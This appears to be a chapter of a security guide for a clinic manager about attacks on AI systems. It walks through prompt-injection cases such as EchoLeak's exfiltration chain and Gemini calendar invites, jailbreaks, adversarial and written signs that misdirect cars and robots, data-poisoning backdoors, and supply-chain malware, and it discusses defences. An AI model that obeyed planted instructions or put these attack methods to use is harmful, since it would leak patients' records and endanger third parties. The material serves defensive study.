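The easiest flaw to spot is a list of affected people that includes only users. If the document covers only staff and patients, whoever wrote it probably worked from the list of accounts and missed the sister and the cyclist, who have none. The manager can test this by picking a real patient's file and checking which line of the analysis covers each person named in it.

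Another bad sign is an analysis that considers only one type of attacker, usually an anonymous outsider with technical skill, because that is whom security products defend against. Such an analysis will favour defences at the edge of the network, which do not stop an employee with a login or a former partner who knows the user's date of birth. Some analyses make the opposite mistake of describing only careless staff and assuming that every message comes from its apparent sender.

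Leveson and Thomas warn against two ways of wording a hazard. The first is wording such as "the model behaves unsafely", which doesn't identify a state that an engineer could prevent. The second is wording such as "the language model fails", which attributes the problem to a component before anybody has looked for other causes.

Finally, the manager should check that the analysis describes a physical or financial loss to a person. Analyses of software often end with "data breach" or "incorrect output" and leave out what happens to anyone as a result. A leaked address matters because a violent man may go there. An analysis that omits such consequences gives no basis for rating that leak as more severe than the loss of a mailing list, so its severity ratings are worth very little.

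## Defending against hostile inputs

The compromise at the top of the practice's table is text planted in an email, which reaches the clinic assistant when it reads the message. A user can also persuade a model to ignore its guardrails to harm somebody else, and a stranger can use a printed image to alter a camera's input. In all these cases the system runs exactly the software its developer shipped, so passwords and virus scanners help little.

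### Why planted instructions work

Early attackers typed hostile prompts into chatbots themselves. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the prompt in material the chatbot will read. They hid text in a web page, and a chatbot that read the page overrode its own rules, as Reddy and Gujral recount in *EchoLeak* (2025).

The reason it works lies in how a language model handles text. The practice's standing instructions, the receptionist's request and the incoming email all reach the model as one long string. Software cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, x₁ to xₙ. The model then computes

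P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats the process until a reply, or a command to a tool, is complete. Nothing in the expression records who wrote which token. Developers do insert markers to show where the practice's instructions end and the email begins, but the markers are tokens too. They change the probabilities and can't forbid anything.

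Older software had a similar problem and largely got rid of it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and attackers used to type fragments of SQL into web forms, which the database then ran as commands. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never run the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns engineers not to expect the same fix here, because a language model has no separate input for data. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone can trick into using privileges they lack on their behalf.

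In one example, a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and an applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling the system to approve him. This harms the other applicants, who lose an interview because of a sentence that nobody at the firm saw.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a security company, worked out how to steal an organisation's files by sending one of its employees an email. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's messages and documents to answer questions. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by the middle of 2024. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack step by step:

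1. The attacker sends an email worded as a routine business request to its human reader. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, and the wording gets past it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about some internal matter. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material, and both end up in the same prompt.
3. Following the planted instructions, Copilot writes an answer that includes the web address of an image, with confidential details built into the address. Microsoft's filter removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
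4. The employee's program tries to load the image without being asked. A browser rule blocked unapproved sites, so the attacker had routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list, which passed the details on to his server.

The employee would not have clicked on anything and would have noticed at most a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction for Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so the answer would not have shown that the email was involved. Engineers call this a "zero-click" attack, although nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question.

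Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed its servers by May, and the details came out in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but they describe a demonstration with no known victim. The possible victims included Copilot's users and anyone else whose salary, illness or contract appeared in a file that an exposed employee could open. People who weren't using Copilot wouldn't have seen even the broken image as a sign that something was wrong.

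The clinic assistant is more exposed than Copilot was. Copilot couldn't send email, so the attacker had to use an image to get the data out. The assistant sends email routinely, so an attacker who gets an instruction past the classifier can have it reply with the records. When a vendor says a product has three layers of filtering, the manager should ask how many of them an attacker would have to get past.

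### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used the same weakness to reach household appliances. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, the title enters the conversation. The planted instructions can then trigger the assistant's other tools, including the one that controls the home.

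The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, in which they deleted calendar entries, extracted emails, located the user, started a video stream over Zoom, switched on a boiler and opened the windows. They attacked only their own accounts and homes, so nobody was harmed. In an ordinary household, such attacks would affect everyone present, including a flatmate who has never used Gemini but walks past the camera.

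They rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Each rating combines the worst of four kinds of damage (financial, operational, safety and privacy) with a "likelihood", which averages six scores for factors such as the equipment, expertise and time an attacker needs. Like the last column of the practice's table, this likelihood measures how easy an attack is, not how often it happens. The attacks are alarmingly easy, since the attacker needs little more than the victim's email address.

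Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers, and the researchers then rated the remaining risk as very low to medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The confirmations protect the user's flatmate only if the user reads them before tapping "yes".

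### Ranking, marking and filtering

The most ambitious defence is to train the model to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a document. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning. The model was given tasks in which instructions of different rank conflict, a short program scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. After this training, a small model given a safety policy behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, down from 6.6%. It also resisted prompt injection better when working as an agent.

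The improvement was uneven. According to OpenAI, the model's score for handling conflicts between top-level and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while its score for conflicts between top-level and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. Its score for how much evaluators prefer its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40, a drop many operators would accept in exchange for the improvement.

Ranking instructions poses a more basic problem at the practice because patients' emails are supposed to have some effect. An email saying "please cancel my appointment on Tuesday" is an instruction in outside content, and the assistant should act on it. A model that ignored all such instructions would be safe but useless. The assistant has to determine what each sender is entitled to request, and the practice can enforce much of this outside the model by limiting the tools it can use.

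A simpler defence is to mark untrusted text, for instance by wrapping each email in labels and telling the model to treat the contents only as information. Reddy and Gujral think separating outside emails from internal documents in this way could have blocked EchoLeak. David C recommends marking as a way to make injection harder, citing Microsoft's finding that it does. Marking can lower an attacker's chances of success but not eliminate them, because the model receives both the labels and the attack as text.

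Classifiers can stop attacks that would have worked on the model. One checks the input before the model processes it, and another checks the output before it goes anywhere. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. Classifiers trained on many examples do better, but they also block some innocent messages, and the EchoLeak attack got past one.

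### What the 2026 figures measure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published attack success rates for several of these settings. The browser figures for Opus 4.5 come directly from Anthropic. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 system card, the safety report Anthropic issued with the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

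| Claude model | Setting | Attacker's effort | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Web browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
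| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports that the largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. The newest model, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when attacks came through the chat, and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach the practice.

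These rates depend on the setting as well as the model. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one setting but succeeded in more than three-quarters of cases in another. The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts (1 − 0.822²⁵). The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some test cases must have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. The practice can't tell from the average which kind it resembles.

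No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and this also applies to injection tests. A fraudster can also try many victims. If one hostile email in a thousand works and he sends one to each of 10,000 clinics, he can expect to get into ten.

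Figures like these are the best evidence against the NCSC's pessimism. David C argues that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has, because models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training, marking and detection all try to add that distinction. The lack of a built-in distinction doesn't mean that any particular attack will succeed. A model can learn a distinction that its design doesn't enforce, and the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on the same test suggests that models are learning this one.

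But engineers can read the code for a parameterised query and see why no input will ever run as a command. Training hasn't given them that assurance about a model, so they can only try inputs and count how many attacks succeed. OpenAI conceded in December 2025, according to The Decoder, that the problem may never be fully solved. The NCSC's position therefore seems the right basis for design, even for a buyer who believes every number in the table. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

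### Users who defeat the guardrails

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victim is usually someone else, such as a woman shown in a fake explicit picture or a pensioner who gets a convincing fake letter from her bank. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (working draft, 26 July 2026), Rescorla doubts that guardrails can stop anyone determined. He calls them "modestly effective" for hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, and says that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is "not practical".

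The first of Rescorla's two arguments concerns the guardrails themselves. Requests come in free-form language and models respond unpredictably, so there is always another phrasing to try. Some successful jailbreaks have been almost silly. One group of researchers got past a variety of models by turning forbidden requests into verse, and others have used role-play. Attackers adapt when developers patch these weaknesses, and Rescorla sees no sign of this ending soon.

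He also argues that even perfect guardrails would not prevent misuse, because anybody can download an open-weight model, whose learned numbers are public, and run it without the developer's filters. Any remaining refusals are built into the weights, and modest retraining removes them with little loss of ability. Uncensored versions of popular models are already circulating, and no developer can recall a model once it is released. He therefore wants policy makers to focus on the consequences of misuse, for example by making it easier to prove where genuine pictures come from.

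But developers report evidence that their defenses work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no sign of a jailbreak of critical severity. It says the company's classifiers have a wider safety margin and acknowledges that they will block some harmless requests as a result. Anthropic says much the same of Opus 5.5. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests from human red-teamers and refuses fewer harmless requests.

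Anthropic also has each model assess a conversation right after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The system flags conversations for review but doesn't block them. The catch rates are measured against another classifier, so a jailbreak that fools both doesn't lower them.

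All this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and the value of "we found none" depends on how thorough the search was. Protection also seems to depend heavily on the added safeguards. In agent tests without them, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

Still, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Rescorla asks whether a capable person can get harmful help from any available model, while the developers ask whether that person can get it from their best one. Rescorla is plainly right about scam letters, because an ordinary open model writes them well enough. But when only the newest hosted models have an ability, a guardrail delays its misuse until open models catch up. By Rescorla's own account, the best Chinese models, which are also the best open ones, have lagged by about six months to a year. That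 delay does little against fraud, but it could help a great deal against a new way of breaking into hospital systems, if the hospitals use the time to repair them.

### Altered road signs

Image classifiers can be attacked without any text. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, often in a way that a person would barely notice or would ignore. On a road sign, the alteration can be a few printed stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, and later work reported high success rates, mostly against models in laboratories. Such attacks can endanger people outside the car, such as pedestrians on a crossing when the car misses a stop sign.

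Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the published attacks on four 2023 or 2024 car models from leading brands. They reproduced three methods of hiding a sign from a car's software. Because they couldn't inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers against two publicly available AI models and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with all three methods and both AI models made 30 combinations. The researchers ran each one three times, at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in good light.

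In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, stickers hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of combinations, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks used on models they weren't designed for. The low overall rate is reassuring, but it understates the risk to that one car.

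Wang and colleagues suggest that the rate was low partly because three of the cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for as little as one second, these cars kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the camera could read it. If they work with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign is pⁿ. An attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there needs only one success, so his chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding a sign works 35% of the time, and faking one is practically certain to work. Successive camera frames look alike, so the moments aren't independent and the true gap is smaller, but hiding is still the harder attack, and it is the only one the road test covered.

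Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the one that failed had it. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that each model they tested represents everything its brand sells. The test also checked only the sign displayed on the dashboard, at walking pace or slightly faster. It doesn't show what a car would do at 40 mph, or what an attacker could do after buying the vulnerable model and practising on it.

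### Written signs that misdirect robots

Some newer robots and experimental vehicles plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. Such a model can treat the words on a sign as an instruction, so anyone can attempt prompt injection by putting a written sign in front of the camera.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, wrote a program that searches for the most effective wording for a sign, then adjusts the sign's colour and other features. They tested the resulting signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle in its way, where the right command is to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign off to one side. InternVL, an open model, gave that command in 17.4% of cases without a sign, so it would have driven into the obstacle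 about one time in six with nobody attacking it. Its rate rose to 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with the sign to one side.

GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated a sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In a simulated city, a drone always chose a clear roof over one strewn with debris. When the debris-strewn roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

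*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) argues that studies like CHAI mostly test whether a model can be tricked into reading the wrong text, when they should test how an agent resolves a conflict between a sign and its user. It adds that attackers can rarely tune a sign's wording and placement as carefully as these studies do, because they don't control the camera's viewpoint. The drone simulation partly answers the first objection, since the drone did land.

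Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used plain notes without any such tuning. Models had to plan from photographs how a robot arm would sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, while a paper note on the table gave conflicting instructions. No arm moved. The researchers tested 20 hostile notes and one harmless one with three layouts, three wordings of the command and three models, running each combination ten times, for 5,670 trials. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The repeats add little evidence, because the researchers used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer to the same picture each time. All three models are also well behind the current leaders, so the rates are a poor guide to a robot bought today.

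Two of the findings are more likely to last. With all three models, attacks succeeded most often when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule (41.2% for Gemini, against 21.3% when the command only named the basket). And in 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning mentioned the note. The model had read the note correctly but wrongly treated it as authoritative, so improving the model's vision would not fix the problem.

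Samarakoon and colleagues then tested three defences. A warning in the prompt to disregard text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification step was 85% to 100% effective. Blanking out all text in the picture before the model received it stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a hospital robot from reading the label on a medicine bottle. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Burbano and colleagues point out that they already struggle with road workers who hold up signs. A car can't check the worker's credentials, but if it ignores every sign it can't check, it will eventually drive into roadworks.

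## Protecting training data, model files and software dependencies

A hostile email or road sign can disrupt an AI system without changing the system itself. An attacker can also tamper with the components used to build it, including the training data, the model file and the surrounding software. The damage then affects everyone who uses the system, long after the attacker has left.

### Where an outsider can get in

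Suppose another developer trained the clinic assistant's model on text from the web (pretraining), adjusted it with a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and published it. The company behind the assistant then downloaded the model file, added some free software packages and connected the result to the practice's documents. An outsider could have changed something at any of these stages.

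| Stage | What an outsider could change | What the assistant might then do |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | A page that developers copy into their training data | Give false medical advice, or misbehave when a trigger appears |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples that outside contractors write | Comply with requests it should refuse |
| Reference documents and stored memory | A leaflet in the practice's library, or a note the assistant saved from an old email | Repeat a false fact to later patients |
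| Downloaded model file | The weights, or the code and templates that come with them | Misdirect records, or install malware |
| Software packages | A new release of a free package | Hand passwords and records to a thief |

Web text is the most exposed training data, since anybody can publish it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists Wikipedia among the sources an attacker can manipulate cheaply, for instance by editing an article just before somebody copies the site for training. It also warns about adapters, small files of extra weights that developers share to give a model a new skill. A developer who merges a malicious adapter with a harmless one can get a model with both the skill and a backdoor.

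Attackers can also poison an agent's long-term memory or reference documents, according to earlier research cited in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A false note in memory affects every task that draws on it, whereas an instruction planted in a single message affects only one. The agent's operator can delete the note once it is found, but nobody can delete a web page from a model that has already learned from it.

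### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning means planting material in training or reference data to change how a system behaves. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text in its training data. If a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase followed by gibberish, the model learns to predict gibberish after that phrase. Almost no clean documents contain the phrase, so the rest of the data does little to weaken this association.

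*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many such documents an attacker needs. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

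They measured success by the rise in perplexity, exp(−average of ln P(token)), which is higher when a text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. That share is s = Nt/D, where N is the number of poisoned documents, t is their average length in tokens and D is the size of the training data in tokens. Here t was 1,680, so 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so D grows with the model. As D grows, an attack that needs a fixed s requires more documents, while one that needs a fixed N requires a smaller share of the data.

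| Training data | Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% of the data | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, the biggest models were the safest, because hardly anyone could plant six million documents unnoticed. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger training set gives the attacker more places to publish without requiring more poisoned documents. But the hypothetical row is an extrapolation, and no model trained in the study was close to that size.

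Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

People who repeat the pretraining study's figure of 250 documents often leave out its limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. The researchers didn't check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a side experiment, more clean training slowly weakened a different backdoor. They also put the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that this step is what limits attackers, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page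 longer. That may be right, but Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so the step may not be very hard.

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and did include the later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when a file path in the user's request contained a certain company's name. The largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure.

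But that 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. All the models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. It doesn't show that 250 web pages can make an agent install malware. More worryingly, the same poison worked better on larger models, and the leading models are far larger than any of those tested.

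### Poisoned medical advice

An attacker can hurt patients without any trigger, by teaching a model something false. Alber, Yang and Alyakin simulated this with the Pile, a popular training dataset, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

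The five dollars covered only writing the articles, not getting them into anyone's training data. NYU Langone, the hospital of one of the researchers, reports that they did show a way to hide fake articles in a website's invisible code, where a program that collects text might pick them up. Unlike a meaningless trigger phrase, a false medical claim also has to compete with a great deal of accurate text on the same subject. The share of poisoned data may therefore matter more for medical claims than it did for the gibberish, though neither study settles this.

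The usual medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. A patient who asks whether a vaccine is safe for her baby could get an answer that endangers the baby, even from a model with an excellent score.

The researchers proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It works whether a falsehood came from an attacker or an ordinary mistake, and it runs on consumer hardware. But the 91.9% figure doesn't measure how often the check would reject good advice, and a database of general facts can't catch advice that is generally true but wrong for a particular patient.

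A practice with limited time should probably worry about planted messages first. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes them as often the more pressing danger for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. This seems right for the clinic assistant, because an email can reach it today, while a poisoned web page has no effect until someone trains a new model on it.

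### Criminals in the supply chain

The poisoning studies are laboratory work. Criminals have had more immediate success by putting ordinary malware where AI developers will install it.

In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake's instructions told users to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The security company that exposed it thought those numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, so the number of real victims is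 unknown. A high download count is poor evidence that a file is safe if attackers can fake the count.

The attack on LiteLLM, a free package that connects programs to AI services, better shows how far the damage can spread. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March 2026, when criminals compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used to check their releases. On 24 March the criminals published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public store for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions were available for about 40 minutes.

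One victim was Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Another criminal group posted samples of what it claimed was Mercor's data, including two videos that purportedly showed contractors talking to the company's AI systems. Mercor's spokeswoman wouldn't comment on whether anyone had accessed contractors' data. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but was in talks about a valuation of $20 billion. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* linked leaked data from more than 2,500 organisations to the LiteLLM breach.

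The contractors were third parties who had no say in which packages Mercor installed, and most had probably never heard of LiteLLM. The thieves seem to have wanted data to sell, but an intruder at a training data supplier could also try to alter the examples before they reach a developer.

An attacker released another poisoned version of LiteLLM in October. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing a master key in May. The company noticed and removed the file but didn't cancel the key, which the attacker used to gain control of LiteLLM's code. Users downloaded the poisoned version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Less than five hours after its release, the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

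### What each protection proves

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since. If a source turns out to be hostile, a developer can use these records to find and remove everything that came from it. The records don't show that the content is true, and a respectable site may carry a malicious edit during the few hours when its data is collected. They are most useful when the dataset is small. The practice could easily record who approved each leaflet in the assistant's library, and could stop the assistant from saving information from unverified emails.

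Data filtering removes suspicious documents before training. If a filter catches a fraction r of the poisoned documents more or less at random, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant 250/(1 − r). For a filter that catches 99%, that is 25,000 documents, which would be a real obstacle. But an attacker who knows the filter will write every document to pass it. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the backdoor's rule in ordinary technical prose worked far better than sample conversations demonstrating it (92.7% against 3.2%), which are also easier to spot. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned fine-tuning data. Data that passes a filter can still contain poison the filter doesn't recognise.

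Some model formats store Python objects, and a program that loads such a file may run code hidden in it. Formats that store only the weights and their labels, such as safetensors, prevent this, but attackers can still put code in other files alongside the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose settings file pointed to malicious code, which ran when a user allowed code supplied with the model to run. Hugging Face gave no warning about a second upload from the same source, though it disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day and investigators found no real victims.

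Another gap is the chat template, a short script in the model file that arranges each prompt before the model processes it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports five models with malicious templates, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two of the templates made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack malware hidden at the end of the file, and three told coding agents to download and run a script. Even a file that contains only numbers can be dangerous, because the numbers determine what the model tells people. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

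A cryptographic signature lets users detect changes made to a file after release. The publisher computes a hash of the file, h = H(f), which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs h with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. A user who checked for OpenAI's key would detect the fake Privacy Filter, but a user who checked only for some valid signature would not.

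A signature also does not show that a file is harmless. In May 2026 criminals spread a worm called Shai-Hulud through packages from Mistral AI, a model developer, and TanStack, a software project. Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026) explains that they stole publishing credentials and released the packages through the projects' own systems. Because those systems had built the malicious packages, the packages carried genuine signatures and accurate certificates stating how and where they were built. The attack also reached two employees' accounts at OpenAI, which lost some credentials and source code and had to replace its own signing certificates.

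A bill of materials lists a product's components, as declared by the supplier. For an AI system, it should include the model, its adapters, data sets and software packages, each with its version. On 24 March, an operator with such a list could have checked in minutes whether its systems contained a poisoned version of LiteLLM. A list of shipped components wouldn't have included Trivy, though, because Trivy was only a tool in LiteLLM's release process. And an entry such as "web text, 2025" wouldn't help an operator find 250 bad pages among billions.

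Pinning means naming the exact version of each package, preferably with its hash, so that the system never picks up a new release automatically. It proves that today's files are the same as yesterday's. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, because the maintainers had pinned its packages. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the attacker put the poisoned version into the Docker registry too, but users who stayed on earlier versions were safe.

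But a pinned package doesn't receive fixes. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before accepting new releases, except for urgent security fixes. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both attacks on LiteLLM. Waiting only helps if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and attackers are trying to prevent that. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes malware that begins with text asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI reviewer will refuse to read any further. Conventional scanners still work on it.

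Tests for backdoors are the weakest of these protections, because a buyer learns almost nothing from a test that doesn't include the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never ran the malicious command on a standard set of clean requests, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models. Searching for the trigger by brute force is impractical, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 250 years.

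The tester is more likely to find a backdoor if its trigger occurs naturally at the target. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded to any file path containing the company's name, including paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. That makes it more dangerous, but the company could also trigger it in a test by using its own paths. The practice can similarly run a sealed-off copy of the assistant on realistic work, with its own name, doctors and pharmacies in the messages, repeating each task many times and recording every action. This testing still won't find a trigger that only the attacker would type.

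## Preventing theft of model weights and leaks of personal data

Signatures and pinned versions can show that somebody has altered a model file, but not that somebody has copied it. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so the developer may not notice the theft for months. Conversations and training records can also leak unnoticed. Companies tend to count such leaks as their own loss, although much of the harm falls on people who have never dealt with those companies.

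### What a thief gains

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its operator. If the weights are stolen, the developer can't check the thief's requests with classifiers, have staff review his suspicious conversations or close his account. The copy retains the model's trained refusals, but the thief can remove them as easily as from an open model. If he uses the model for fraud, his victims can't report him to an operator able to cut off his access.

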